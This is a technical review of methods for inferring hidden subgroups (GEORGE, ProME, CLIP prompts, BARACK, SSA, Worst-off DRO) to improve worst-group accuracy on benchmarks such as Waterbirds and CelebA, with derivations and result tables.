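The BiT cluster contains roughly 1,000 faces, about 940 of them blond men, while the default cluster contains roughly 8,700 faces. The BiT cluster misses more than 400 of the 1,387 blond men, but the average loss that Group DRO computes for it depends mostly on blond men, while the average for the default cluster depends mostly on blond women. On faces that aren't blond, where men and women are nearly balanced, the BiT clusters separated men from women with about 95% accuracy.

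Sohoni and colleagues replaced one number from a strongly regularized network with 2,048 numbers from a pretrained one, and also replaced Gaussian mixtures with k-means, so the experiment doesn't show that task-trained embeddings lack the information. Since Seo and colleagues did much better with the full embeddings of a task-trained network, part of GEORGE's failure on CelebA may come from reducing each face to one number.

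Using pretrained BiT embeddings also shortened the first stage. On CelebA, computing and clustering them took 46 minutes, while training the ERM network they replaced took about two and a half hours.

### Why a pretrained embedding can cluster by the wrong thing

On Waterbirds, U-MNIST and ISIC, clusters of BiT embeddings had worse purity and recall for the weak subclasses than clusters from the task-trained network. On U-MNIST, the 8s never formed their own cluster. Sohoni and colleagues conclude that these datasets need task-specific information.

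One reason is that an accuracy gap between subclasses guarantees only that the classifier's own embeddings of them differ. BiT might embed two subclasses in the same region even though the classifier is much more accurate on one than on the other.

The other reason concerns which split a clustering algorithm prefers when several are possible. Suppose a feature divides a class of $n$ examples into shares $p$ and $1-p$, whose centres lie a distance $d$ apart. Splitting the class along that feature reduces the k-means objective, the total squared distance to the cluster centres, by

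$$n\,p(1-p)\,d^2.$$

A feature that divides the class in half, such as which way the head is turned, gives $0.25\,nd^2$. Gender among blond faces, with $p = 0.06$, gives only $0.056\,nd^2$ at the same distance. Two clusters will therefore separate the faces by gender only if the two gender centres lie more than twice as far apart as those of any evenly split feature. For the 8s in U-MNIST, which make up 1.2% of their class, the centres must be about 4.6 times as far apart. A large pretrained network represents many features unrelated to the task, and the clustering may split on any of them instead of the one that matters. Using more clusters allows more splits, but the clustering may still split on several common features before it separates a rare group.

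This calculation suggests when BiT should work. Gender is a prominent difference between portraits, and faces in CelebA are cropped and centred, so few other differences are as prominent. Digits differ in slant and thickness as well as shape, and nothing about pretraining on photographs should make a network represent shape more strongly. This explanation fits the results, though Sohoni and colleagues did not test it directly.

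Task training can also make subclasses easier to find. Nguyen and Kornblith trained networks on the broad classes of BREEDS, a set of benchmarks built from ImageNet in which each broad class contains several narrower categories. They then clustered the embeddings of held-out images within each class and compared the clusters with the true categories. When the categories in a class were visually related, the match was poor but better than chance. When they assigned the categories to classes at random, so that each class held unrelated things, the match was much better. Their explanation is that a network can't find one feature shared by unrelated objects, so the simplest solution is to learn separate features for each.

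U-MNIST resembles the shuffled case. The digits in the class "below 5" have no common shape, so a network trained on it has to learn something about each digit. This may be why ordinary ERM embeddings worked well there.

### Neural collapse

Long training could in principle destroy the structure that clustering needs. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described neural collapse, in which the embeddings of each class converge toward the class average in the last phase of training. If every waterbird had the same embedding, no algorithm could recover the background from it.

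Real networks approach this limit without reaching it, and clustering within a class depends only on relative distances. Suppose two subclasses have centres 4 units apart and each has a spread of 1. If training shrinks the class a hundredfold, the centres are 0.04 apart and the spread is 0.01, so a clustering algorithm finds the same clusters. The silhouette score also stays the same, because it is a ratio of distances. Collapse makes subclasses harder to separate only if the distance between their centres shrinks faster than the spread around them.

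Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2022) tested this by merging pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as animals and vehicles, into larger classes and training on those. According to Nguyen and Kornblith, the embeddings of each merged class still had internal structure after extensive training, and clustering could recover the original classes. Seo and colleagues similarly found that gender stays visible after 100 epochs on CelebA.

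This evidence and the BREEDS results don't cover the hardest case, a rare subclass in a network that fits its training data perfectly. The original CIFAR-10 classes are equal in size, and the BREEDS categories are nearly equal. Nguyen and Kornblith also clustered held-out images, whereas GEORGE clusters the training images, on which collapse is strongest. Nguyen and Kornblith's results on related categories show that recovery can be poor even without a rare group.

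### Embeddings from early in training

An alternative is to use the network before it has fitted the exceptions, because neural networks tend to learn simple, prominent features first (simplicity bias). If the background is easier to learn than the bird, an early model classifies by background and its errors reveal the minority groups.

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* turns this into a formula. Let $\rho$ be the share of training examples whose spurious attribute points to the right label, and suppose that the first model's predictions follow the spurious attribute except with a small probability $\epsilon$. Then the share of minority examples among the errors is

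$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho+(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

With the Waterbirds value $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, minority examples make up 72% of the errors, compared with 5% of the whole dataset. This share is very sensitive to $\epsilon$ because the majority is 19 times as large as the minority. It falls to 32% at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and to 17% at $\epsilon = 0.2$, even though the errors in the latter case still contain 80% of the minority examples.

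The paper's method builds a tree of classifiers that sends correctly classified examples to an "easy" branch and misclassified ones to a "hard" branch. In its experiments, 82% of the landbirds on water, 73% of the blond men and 71% of the 8s ended up in the hard branches, but only 47% of the benign skin lesions without a coloured patch did. About half of the benign lesions in ISIC have no patch, and an ordinary model classifies many of them correctly, so misclassification is a poor way to find them. GEORGE's clusters, once merged, identified the benign lesions without a patch almost perfectly.

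Choosing a training checkpoint to take embeddings from is hard without group labels. Nguyen and Kornblith found that recovery of the subclasses fluctuated substantially over 400 epochs on most of their datasets, though on the shuffled dataset it stayed nearly constant in most layers after epoch 100. A checkpoint may therefore work well by luck, particularly when the subclasses are similar.

### ProME: splitting by the representation in training

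GEORGE trains one network to find the groups and a second to use them. As the second network learns different features, the groups may no longer match the examples it handles poorly. *ProME* addresses this by taking the groups from the same network it goes on to train.

After five epochs of ordinary training, ProME scales every embedding to length 1, computes the class prototypes and scales them to length 1 too. Each example's margin is its cosine similarity to the prototype of its own class minus its similarity to the other prototype. A typical waterbird with similarities of 0.8 and 0.3 has a margin of 0.5, while a waterbird on land with similarities of 0.5 and 0.6 has a margin of −0.1. ProME then splits the training set into two groups, which it calls environments. One contains the examples at or below the median margin of the whole training set, and the other contains those above it. Training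 then continues with penalties that discourage the network from performing differently on the two environments.

The rule works only if the network has learned the shortcut. In the paper's idealized model, each embedding is the sum of a class part, a spurious part and noise. The average margin is $2\beta\lVert v\rVert^2$ higher for examples that follow the shortcut than for examples that break it, where $v$ is the spurious direction and $\beta$ measures how strongly the prototypes differ along it. If the network does not use the background, $\beta$ is zero and the margins contain no information about it.

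A median split also limits how pure the low-margin half can be. The two minority groups in Waterbirds contain 240 of 4,795 training images, so even a perfect ranking would leave that half only 10% minority. *ProME* reports minority shares of 68% in the low-margin half and 1% in the other, but those shares come from test images, where minority groups are far more common.

The reported balanced accuracy on the training set is 0.74. This averages the share of minority examples placed in the low-margin half and the share of other examples placed in the high-margin half. A perfect ranking would score only 0.76, so a score of 0.74 implies that about 95% of the minority examples land in the low-margin half. The rule has high recall, but its purity is very low because most examples in that half are not minority examples.

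The researchers tested whether the source of the partition matters by running four variants on Waterbirds, changing one element at a time. They measured worst-group accuracy before and after refitting the last layer on group-balanced validation data, a step they call classifier repair.

| Variant | Before refitting (%) | After refitting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Margins from the network in training | 78.9 ± 3.6 | 90.3 ± 1.8 |
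| Losses from the network in training | 81.2 ± 1.1 | 91.6 ± 1.2 |
| Margins from a separate, frozen network | 69.0 ± 3.4 | 90.6 ± 1.0 |
| Margins from the network in training, no penalty | 73.0 ± 1.0 | 90.7 ± 1.7 |

Before refitting, margins from the network in training score 10 points higher than margins from a frozen network. The frozen partition scores below the variant that ignores its partition, so groups from the wrong representation can lower the score. After refitting, all four variants are within 1.3 points of each other, with only three runs each. Splitting by loss scores slightly higher than splitting by margin in both columns, so these results don't support choosing prototypes over the simpler signal.

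In a second comparison, on Waterbirds, prototypes reached 90.3% and a loss split reached 86.8%. But those prototypes had information that ordinary ProME lacks, because they used true group labels from the training set to balance the class averages.

Most of the final accuracy comes from the group-labelled validation set. When the researchers kept the ProME network fixed and refitted its last layer on group-balanced training data instead of the validation set, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.5% to 73.8%. The training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, too few to fit the layer well. On CelebA, where the smallest group has 1,387 examples, it fell from 89.4% to 87.6%.

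DFR, which refits the last layer of an ordinary network on the same kind of validation data, reaches 92.9% on Waterbirds, compared with ProME's headline result of 93.1%. ProME's gain over DFR is larger on CivilComments, from 70.1% to 78.7%, but the DFR figures come from an earlier paper with its own training settings. ProME also adds a bound on worst-group risk, which holds only if the inferred halves resemble the true groups closely enough. For someone with no group labels, the relevant column is the one before refitting, and even there the researchers used labelled validation data to track the best checkpoint.

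### Self-supervised and foundation-model embeddings

Self-supervised networks learn without class labels. BYOL, for example, trains a network so that its embedding of one altered version of an image predicts its embedding of another. This training does not push the network to discard features just because they are irrelevant to the class label, or to emphasize the features that cause errors.

Nguyen and Kornblith compared BYOL with supervised networks by clustering images of flowers, satellite scenes, pets and cars, which none of the networks had been trained to classify. BYOL, trained on all of ImageNet, gave purer clusters than supervised networks trained on the smaller BREEDS subsets. It did worse than a supervised network trained on the same ImageNet images when clustering pets and cars, which requires telling apart breeds and car models. Training on a broader set of images can therefore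 matter more than having labels, though labels still help with fine distinctions.

The DINO models are also self-supervised and learn by a method related to BYOL's, so the BYOL result is a reasonable first guess for them. Many DINO models are vision transformers, though, and Nguyen and Kornblith found that transformers trained with class labels separated subclasses worse than a ResNet-50 did. This may not hold for self-supervised transformers, so a user should test the particular model on their own data.

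High accuracy on other tasks is a poor guide to clustering quality. Nguyen and Kornblith compared nine training losses on ImageNet. The standard softmax loss produced the features that transferred best with simple classifiers, but other choices, including dropout and label smoothing, produced better clusters. Clustering has no labels to guide it, whereas a linear classifier can use labels to find a direction that separates two groups, even if that direction accounts for little of the total variation.

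General-purpose representations such as CLIP embeddings can be unreliable for clustering. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs to give matching images and texts similar embeddings. In *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether k-means on CLIP features could recover the spurious attribute. They used UMAP and set the number of clusters to the number of values the attribute had. They reported the accuracy of the attribute labels on the group where the labels were least accurate.

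| Source of attribute labels | CLIP version | Waterbirds (%) | CelebA (%) | MetaShift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means clusters | ResNet-50 | 57.1 | 95.5 | 16.8 |
| k-means clusters | ViT-L/14 | 17.9 | 62.4 | 13.3 |
| Correct or wrong ERM prediction | ResNet-50 | 5.4 | 12.9 | 37.2 |
| Correct or wrong ERM prediction | ViT-L/14 | 16.1 | 16.5 | 40.3 |
| CLIP with text prompts | ResNet-50 | 68.1 | 95.8 | 84.9 |
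| CLIP with text prompts | ViT-L/14 | 72.0 | 97.1 | 85.3 |

MetaShift is a set of cat and dog photographs in which cats mostly appear indoors and dogs outdoors. On CelebA, clusters of the ResNet-50 features recovered gender almost as well as text prompts did, in line with the BiT experiment. ViT-L/14, a transformer and the stronger CLIP model, gave worse clusters than ResNet-50 on all three datasets. At 17.9%, fewer than one in five images of the worst group landed in the cluster for their background. Guessing between two backgrounds would get half of them right, so the clusters must have followed some other feature.

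### Vision-language models as group labellers

The last two rows of the table use text prompts instead of clustering. A vision-language model such as CLIP embeds images and text in the same space, so a user can write one sentence for each value of the spurious attribute, such as "a photo of a bird in a forest" and "a photo of a bird on water". Each image gets the attribute value of the sentence whose embedding is closest to its own. Combining this value with the known class label gives a pseudo group label, without annotating groups or training on them.

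This removes the main weakness of clustering, since the sentences specify which feature to look for. But someone has to know the attribute beforehand, so the main advantage of clustering is lost. A prompt about backgrounds would not have revealed the crossed 7s in U-MNIST or the lesions that needed a biopsy.

The accuracies in the table are also closer to recall than to purity. On Waterbirds, a worst-group accuracy of 72.0% means that CLIP assigns the right background to at least 40 of the 56 waterbirds on land. But if it mislabels the background of 28% of the waterbirds on water, it adds 296 of them to the same pseudo group, and purity falls to 12%. On CelebA, an accuracy of 97.1% guarantees a purity of roughly two thirds for blond men. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* measures both purity and recall for the worst-group examples that its biased models find in CLIP features, which is more informative.

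Jiang and colleagues then used their labels for prompt tuning, which keeps CLIP fixed and learns only a few vectors in the text input. With ViT-L/14, their method reached 86.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 88.4% on CelebA. Ordinary prompt tuning without group labels reached 58.4% and 23.9%. Group DRO with true labels reached 87.4% and 88.9% in the same setting, so the errors in the inferred labels seem to have reduced accuracy only slightly. However, Group DRO and their method weight the groups differently, which may explain part of the result.

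More recent work uses the same labelling step in classifiers that need no training. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) uses a set of reference images to estimate how each group is distributed in CLIP-like embedding space. When the groups of those images are unknown, a variant called DAT* infers them from attribute prompts, so the user must still be able to describe the attribute in words.

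The task is harder when there are several spurious attributes. The number of groups is the number of classes multiplied by the number of values of each attribute (*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, 2026), so two classes and three attributes with two values each give 16 groups. If a model labels each attribute correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all three right for only 73% of the images. Most of the images it assigns to the rarest combinations will be mislabeled.

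### Checks before committing to an embedding

The following checks need at most a few labelled examples, and most need none.

1. Compare the ERM model's accuracy across the clusters, using held-out data. On CelebA, the worst BiT cluster had an accuracy of 33.9%, fairly close to the true worst-group accuracy of 40.3%, while the worst default cluster had 56.7%. If every cluster in a class has about the same accuracy, the clusters probably follow something irrelevant to the model's errors. This check says little about clusters built from the loss or the perpendicular component, because cutting by error produces an accuracy gap whatever the examples have in common.

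2. Do not compare silhouette scores across networks. BiT embeddings scored lower than ERM embeddings on every dataset, even CelebA. The score is more useful for choosing the number of clusters within one embedding.

3. Repeat the procedure with different random seeds and compare the assignments. Nguyen and Kornblith found that networks trained from different seeds matched the true categories equally well on average but put different images together. Their measure of agreement, the adjusted Rand index, is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for unrelated ones. A group that appears in only one run is a poor basis for training.

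4. Look at a sample of images from each cluster and try to name what they share. If the answer is pose or lighting, try another layer or another network. Nguyen and Kornblith also found that scaling every embedding to length 1 before clustering improved the match, which costs almost nothing to try.

5. If the suspected attribute is known, label it for about 30 images from each cluster. The resulting purity estimate has a standard error of at most 9 points, easily enough to tell 0.14 from 0.93. Estimating recall requires labelled members of the rare group from the whole class, and among 100 random blond faces only about six are men. Sohoni and colleagues suggest using a small set with true subclass labels to choose between embeddings, either by how well the clusters overlap with the subclasses or by the worst-group accuracy of the model trained on them. The same set can test a vision-language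 model's prompts, provided that it includes minority examples from every class.

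## Spreading a few group annotations over the training set

A few dozen group labels are enough to check a set of clusters, and they can also be used to train a network that predicts the groups of the remaining training examples. BARACK and SSA, which appeared at about the same time, turned this idea into complete training procedures.

### The two-stage recipe

Both methods follow the same outline:

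1. Choose the attribute that defines the groups and annotate it for a small number of examples. These form the group-labelled set.
2. Train a network on part of that set to predict the group, and use the rest to choose the best version of the network.
3. Run this predictor over the unannotated training examples and give each one a pseudo group label.
4. Train a second network to predict the class, using Group DRO on the inferred groups.

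A simpler method is to run Group DRO on only the group-labelled examples. In BARACK, Sohoni and colleagues compared this with spreading the group labels over the training set, using 32 annotated training examples from each group and another 32 per group for validation. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Group DRO, annotated examples only | BARACK-Base | Group DRO, all true labels |
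|---|---|---|---|
| U-MNIST | 85.4 | 96.9 | 98.6 |
| Waterbirds | 86.9 | 89.6 | 90.9 |
| CelebA | 76.6 | 83.8 | 89.3 |
| U-CIFAR10 | 88.6 | 94.5 | 97.0 |

The predictor uses the annotations for a fairly easy task, such as telling men's faces from women's. The second network can then learn hair colour from all 162,770 faces in CelebA instead of only 128 of them. The gain is smallest on Waterbirds, probably because 32 of the 56 waterbirds on land are annotated, which leaves only 24 for the predictor to find.

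Drawing equal numbers of examples from each group is easy when a benchmark already has group labels. Without those labels, an annotator would have to look through about 560 random blond faces in CelebA to find 32 men.

### BARACK-Base

The basic version, BARACK-Base, trains its group predictor only on the annotated examples. Sohoni and colleagues used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet for all benchmarks except U-MNIST, where a small network sufficed. A smaller ResNet-18 did worse in their preliminary experiments, even though the annotated sets were tiny. With eight annotations per group, the predictor for Waterbirds has 32 training images, so they trained it for thousands of passes through the data and randomly cropped and flipped the images.

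The predictor also uses the class label, which every training example already has. Let $f_g(x)$ be the network's raw score, or logit, for group $g$ on input $x$, and let $\hat P(g\mid y)$ be the share of group $g$ among the annotated examples of class $y$. The predicted probability of group $g$ is

$$p(g\mid x,y)=\frac{\exp\big(f_g(x)+\log \hat P(g\mid y)\big)}{\sum_{g'}\exp\big(f_{g'}(x)+\log \hat P(g'\mid y)\big)}.$$

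A group outside class $y$ has a share of zero, so its probability is zero. In Sohoni and colleagues' experiments, the annotated groups were equal in size, so the extra term was the same for every group in the class and only ruled out groups from other classes.

For example, suppose the network gives a photograph of a waterbird these scores: 2.0 for landbird on land, 0.5 for landbird on water, 1.2 for waterbird on land and 0.7 for waterbird on water. Without the class label, the best guess is landbird on land, with a probability of 51%. Once the label rules out both landbird groups, waterbird on land gets 62% and waterbird on water 38%.

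Sohoni and colleagues trained the predictor with Group DRO too, so that it would learn to recognize every group, not just the easy ones. With 32 annotations per group, the predictor correctly identified at least 91.5% of each group on Waterbirds, 85.9% on CelebA, 87.7% on U-MNIST and 67.9% on U-CIFAR10. The second stage uses true group labels for the annotated examples and predicted labels for the rest.

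The ImageNet starting point could have made the task artificially easy, because ImageNet may overlap with the benchmark images. Sohoni and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with RotNet, a network pretrained without labels. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell to 38.4% for ERM, 73.3% for BARACK and 79.6% for Group DRO with all true labels. With data augmentation (randomly altered copies of the images), the figures were 56.0%, 83.0% and 85.1%. BARACK closed most of the gap between ERM and Group DRO in both cases, so its advantage doesn't depend on ImageNet labels.

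### Removing the class label

When Sohoni and colleagues removed the class label from the predictor's inputs, final worst-group accuracy dropped on every dataset, often by 10 points or more. On most datasets, the predictor's own worst-group accuracy also fell, by as much as 20 points. They suggest that the class label matters most when there is a spurious attribute. For example, a predictor given the label "waterbird" only has to recognize the background to infer the group.

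On U-CIFAR10, by contrast, removing the class label lowered the predictor's worst-group accuracy by only 1 to 5 points, but the final model's fell by 8 to 11. A likely reason is that a predictor without the class label can put examples from one class into a group that belongs to the other. The training set has 204 airplanes and 3,976 birds, and both often appear against the sky. If the predictor labelled 2% of the birds as airplanes, the inferred airplane group would gain about 80 birds. Group DRO would then average the loss on these birds with the loss on the airplanes, but the predictor's accuracy on each group would barely change.

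### BARACK-SSL: using the unannotated examples

BARACK-Base trains the predictor only on the annotated images. The variant BARACK-SSL also uses the unannotated images, through a semi-supervised method called FixMatch. FixMatch predicts a label for an unlabelled image and, if the prediction is confident enough, trains the network to give the same answer on a distorted copy of that image. BARACK-SSL uses the class label in the same way as before.

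Sohoni and colleagues added FixMatch to BARACK on U-CIFAR10, using eight training annotations per group, or 80 in total. The group predictor's accuracy on its worst group rose from 42.9% to 83.7%, and the final model's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.4% to 94.0%. BARACK then closed 65% of the gap between ERM (88.4%) and Group DRO with all true group labels (97.0%), up from 23% without FixMatch. BARACK-Base needed 32 annotations per group to do about as well.

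They ran this preliminary test on only one benchmark, derived from CIFAR-10, a dataset on which they note FixMatch performs especially well. All but one of the benchmark's ten groups are nearly equal in size, so the test gives little evidence about data where most groups differ greatly in size.

### SSA: pseudo-labels and data splits

SSA was a semi-supervised method from the start. Its predictor estimates the spurious attribute $a$ instead of the whole group, and the pseudo group label combines that estimate with the known class. Let $\hat p(a\mid x)$ be the probability that the predictor gives to attribute value $a$, and let $\hat a(x)$ be the value with the highest probability. Nam and colleagues train the predictor on the sum of two losses. On annotated examples, the loss is the ordinary cross-entropy (CE), which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true value:

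$$\ell_{\text{sup}}=\mathrm{CE}\big(\hat p(\cdot\mid x),\,a\big).$$

On unannotated examples, the predictor's own best guess takes the place of the true value, but only if its confidence reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$\ell_{\text{unsup}}=\mathbf 1\Big\{\max_a \hat p(a\mid x)\ge\tau\Big\}\cdot \mathrm{CE}\big(\hat p(\cdot\mid x),\,\hat a(x)\big).$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.95, a face that the predictor scores as 97% likely to be male enters training as male, with a loss of 0.03. A face scored at 90% contributes nothing but may enter later if the predictor becomes more confident.

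The second loss makes the predictor more confident in its existing predictions, including the wrong ones. Nam and colleagues therefore never let a predictor label the examples it trained on. They split the unannotated training set into three parts, train a predictor on two of them, and use it to label the third. Repeating this for each part gives every example a label from a predictor that did not train on it. This final labelling uses no confidence threshold, so even examples with uncertain predictions get labels.

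The splits helped on CelebA, where Nam and colleagues used 5% or 10% of the validation set as the group-labelled set. Without the splits, the predictor's accuracy on blond men fell from 75.7% to 71.7% with 5% and from 83.6% to 76.3% with 10%. On Waterbirds, removing the splits changed accuracy by at most 1.7 points in any group.

On one graphics card, training the three predictors in the first stage took 9 hours for Waterbirds, 6 for CelebA, 12 for MultiNLI and 21 for CivilComments. The second stage took 2.3, 12, 6.2 and 12.5 hours on the same datasets, in that order. Nam and colleagues did not tune the length of the first stage for speed, so it could probably be shortened.

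### Majority bias and the group-wise threshold

A single confidence threshold disadvantages minority groups. The predictor trains on many blond women and few blond men, so it becomes confident about the women sooner. More women then pass the threshold and are added to the training data, which makes the predictor even more likely to label a blond face as female. Some blond men pass the threshold with the wrong label, which reinforces the error.

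Nam and colleagues' remedy is to give each group its own threshold, so that about the same number of examples from every group enters training. Let $D_L(g)$ be the annotated training examples of group $g$, and let $D_U(g,\tau)$ be the unannotated ones that the predictor assigns to $g$ with a confidence of at least $\tau$. The group with the fewest annotated examples, $g_{\min}$, gets a fixed threshold of 0.95. Every other group gets the smallest threshold $\tau_g$ that satisfies

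$$\lvert D_L(g)\rvert+\lvert D_U(g,\tau_g)\rvert\ \le\ \lvert D_L(g_{\min})\rvert+\lvert D_U(g_{\min},0.95)\rvert.$$

The method recomputes these thresholds at each training step.

5% of CelebA's validation set is 993 faces, 8 of them blond men. The predictor trains on half of these faces. The following table shows which faces it trained on when its worst-group accuracy was highest.

| | Women, not blond | Men, not blond | Blond women | Blond men | Share of blond men |
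|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated faces | 213 | 206 | 71 | 4 | 0.81% |
| Unannotated faces, by true group | 47,750 | 44,617 | 15,240 | 906 | 0.83% |
| Used with a fixed threshold | 45,897 | 43,201 | 15,344 | 712 | 0.68% |
| Used with group-wise thresholds | 501 | 528 | 681 | 716 | 29.5% |

With the fixed threshold, 712 of the 105,154 faces were counted as blond men, a smaller share than in the data. These counts use the inferred groups. They include 15,344 "blond women", but this part of the data has only 15,240, so at least 104 of them must be men.

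The adaptive rule limits every group to 4 + 712 = 716 faces. The other groups were somewhat below the limit, for a total of 2,426 faces. These counts include the annotated faces, so 288 of the 501 non-blond women were unannotated. These 288 were the most confident 0.9% of the 32,926 whose predictions would have passed the fixed threshold. Nam and colleagues report exactly 712 confident blond men under both rules, which is an odd coincidence for two separately trained networks.

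The adaptive rule removes most of the other faces from the loss rather than showing the predictor more blond men. In a random batch of 64 unannotated faces, about 62 contribute to the loss under the fixed threshold, compared with one or two under the adaptive rule. The faces that remain from the large groups are the ones the predictor is most confident about, so their loss is close to zero and they hardly change the network.

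The next table gives the predictor's recall for each group, again with 5% of the validation set. The last column is the estimated purity of the inferred blond men group, calculated from these recalls and the 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men in the training set.

| Predictor trained on | Women, not blond (%) | Men, not blond (%) | Blond women (%) | Blond men (%) | Purity, blond men (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
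| Annotated faces only | 88.0 | 89.7 | 96.3 | 68.7 | 53 |
| Plus pseudo-labels, fixed threshold | 92.2 | 94.2 | 98.4 | 67.8 | 72 |
| Plus pseudo-labels, group-wise thresholds | 83.3 | 90.6 | 92.7 | 75.7 | 39 |

Pseudo-labels with a fixed threshold improved recall for the three larger groups and slightly reduced it for blond men. The adaptive rule raised recall for blond men by about 8 points but lowered it for the other groups. With 10% of the validation set, the fixed threshold raised recall for blond men from 70.4% to 76.4%, and the adaptive rule raised it further to 83.6%. A fixed threshold therefore seems to hurt recall for blond men when annotations are very scarce.

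The adaptive rule finds about 110 more blond men than the fixed threshold does, but it also puts about 1,300 more blond women in the group inferred to be blond men, which lowers the group's estimated purity. Nam and colleagues judged the rules by recall, which doesn't penalize these extra women. Whether the adaptive rule is better overall depends on how much impure groups harm the second stage, and comparing the predictors alone cannot settle that.

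Choosing the best predictor is also difficult with so few annotations. Nam and colleagues choose the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on the other half of the annotated set. When the annotated set is 5% of the CelebA validation set, that half contains about four blond men, so a single man changes the measured accuracy on them by about 25 percentage points.

Nam and colleagues also applied the group-wise thresholds to ordinary class prediction on CIFAR-10, where the largest class had 100 times as many labelled images as the smallest. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the ten classes, was 86.1%, compared with 65.6% for FixMatch and 77.4% for the better of two methods designed for unequal classes. However, the unlabelled images were divided equally among the classes, which favours a rule that draws equal numbers from each, whereas the largest unannotated group in CelebA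 is about 50 times the size of the smallest.

### What the annotations buy

Methods such as JTT, which gives extra weight to examples a first model misclassifies, also need group-labelled data, but only to tune their settings. SSA trains on the same annotations. Nam and colleagues compared the two, using each benchmark's full validation set as the group-labelled set. Worst-group accuracies are in percent.

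| Benchmark | JTT | SSA | Group DRO, all true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.7 | 89.0 | 89.2 |
| CelebA | 81.1 | 89.8 | 88.5 |
| MultiNLI | 72.6 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| CivilComments | 69.3 | 69.9 | 69.1 |

SSA is within about a point of Group DRO with true group labels on all four datasets. The JTT figures come from the JTT paper, so small differences between the first two columns mean little. On CivilComments, Group DRO with true labels does no better than JTT, so better group inference would not help there.

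The Waterbirds validation set is unusually helpful for training a group predictor because it has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set that the predictor has to label. Smaller group-labelled sets are a fairer test, and SSA's accuracy fell only modestly when Nam and colleagues cut the validation set to 5% of its size.

Clustering can come close to methods that use a few group labels without using any itself. On CelebA, GEORGE with BiT embeddings reached 87.3%, compared with 86.7% for SSA with group labels for 5% of the validation set. But BiT did worse on the other benchmarks, and a user with no annotations could not have reliably known that CelebA was the exception.

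### Worst-off DRO: training without predicting groups

Predicting a group label can itself be harmful. People may choose not to disclose their race or gender, and a predictor would guess it anyway. Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, object that a wrong guess misrepresents a person, a correct one violates their privacy, and someone could misuse either. Their method, Worst-off DRO, considers every group assignment that fits the available information and trains against the worst one, instead of estimating the missing labels.

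Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on example $i$, $q_j$ the weight of group $j$ and $\hat g_{ij}$ the share of example $i$ that an assignment places in group $j$. Shares may be fractions. The objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q}\ \max_{\hat g\in\mathcal C}\ \sum_j q_j\,\frac{\sum_i \hat g_{ij}\,\ell_i}{\sum_i \hat g_{ij}}.$$

The constraint set $\mathcal C$ contains the assignments that meet three conditions:

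1. The shares of each example are non-negative and add up to 1.
2. An example with a disclosed group belongs entirely to that group.
3. The total share of each group $j$ across the $N$ training examples is within $\epsilon$ of a target $\bar p_j$, which is known in advance or estimated from the disclosed labels.

If the true assignment is in $\mathcal C$, the worst assignment in $\mathcal C$ has at least as high a loss as the true one. The objective is then an upper bound on the Group DRO loss with true labels, so making it small also makes the true worst-group loss small. GEORGE and BARACK have no such guarantee when their predicted group labels are wrong.

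In each training step, a standard optimization solver finds the worst assignment for the current losses, the network takes a gradient step, and then the weights of groups with high losses increase, as in ordinary Group DRO. To make the assignment problem solvable, Lokhande and colleagues replace the denominator with a constant based on the target share.

Suppose three examples have losses of 3, 2 and 1, and groups 1 and 2 have target shares of 60% and 40% and weights of 0.8 and 0.2. With $\epsilon=0$, group 1 must receive 1.8 examples and group 2 must receive 1.2. The worst assignment puts the first example and 80% of the second into group 1, and the rest into group 2. Group 1 then has an average loss of 2.56 and group 2 an average of 1.17. Without the third condition, all three examples would go into group 1 regardless of their losses.

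The method therefore tends to fill a rare group that has a high weight with the highest-loss examples. For Waterbirds, with $\epsilon=0$ and few disclosed labels, the inferred "waterbirds on land" could be just the 56 images with the highest losses. Some of these could be landbirds, because the constraint set does not use the class label.

In BARACK, Sohoni and colleagues suggest that the upper bound may be "quite loose", and the guarantee itself points the same way. With $K$ disclosed labels, the constraint set with tolerance $\delta+\epsilon$ contains the true share of a given group with a probability of at least

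$$1-2e^{-2N\epsilon^2}-2e^{-2K\delta^2}.$$

Waterbirds has $N=4{,}795$, and Lokhande and colleagues kept $K=508$ labels. For the formula to give a 95% guarantee, the tolerance must be about 9 percentage points, with $\delta=0.06$ and $\epsilon=0.03$. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the data, so the constraint would allow their share to be anywhere from 0% to about 10%. A tighter tolerance may work in practice, but the formula would no longer guarantee it at 95%.

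The guarantee also assumes that group labels are missing completely at random. If members of one group withhold their group label more often than others, that group's estimated share will be too small. Lokhande and colleagues suggest raising $\epsilon$ or modelling who withholds the information.

They tested the method with about 10% of the group labels on Waterbirds, CelebA, CMNIST (digits coloured red or green) and Adult (census records grouped by race and sex). The table gives accuracy on the minority group in percent. "High-loss DRO" is an earlier method that uses no group labels and trains only on examples whose loss exceeds a threshold.

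| Benchmark | ERM | High-loss DRO | Group DRO, disclosed labels only | Worst-off DRO | Group DRO, all true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60 | 65 | 44 | 65 | 83 |
| CMNIST | 13 | 10 | 36 | 39 | 50 |
| Adult | 68 | 68 | 67 | 71 | 82 |
| CelebA | 45 | 39 | 40 | 49 | 80 |

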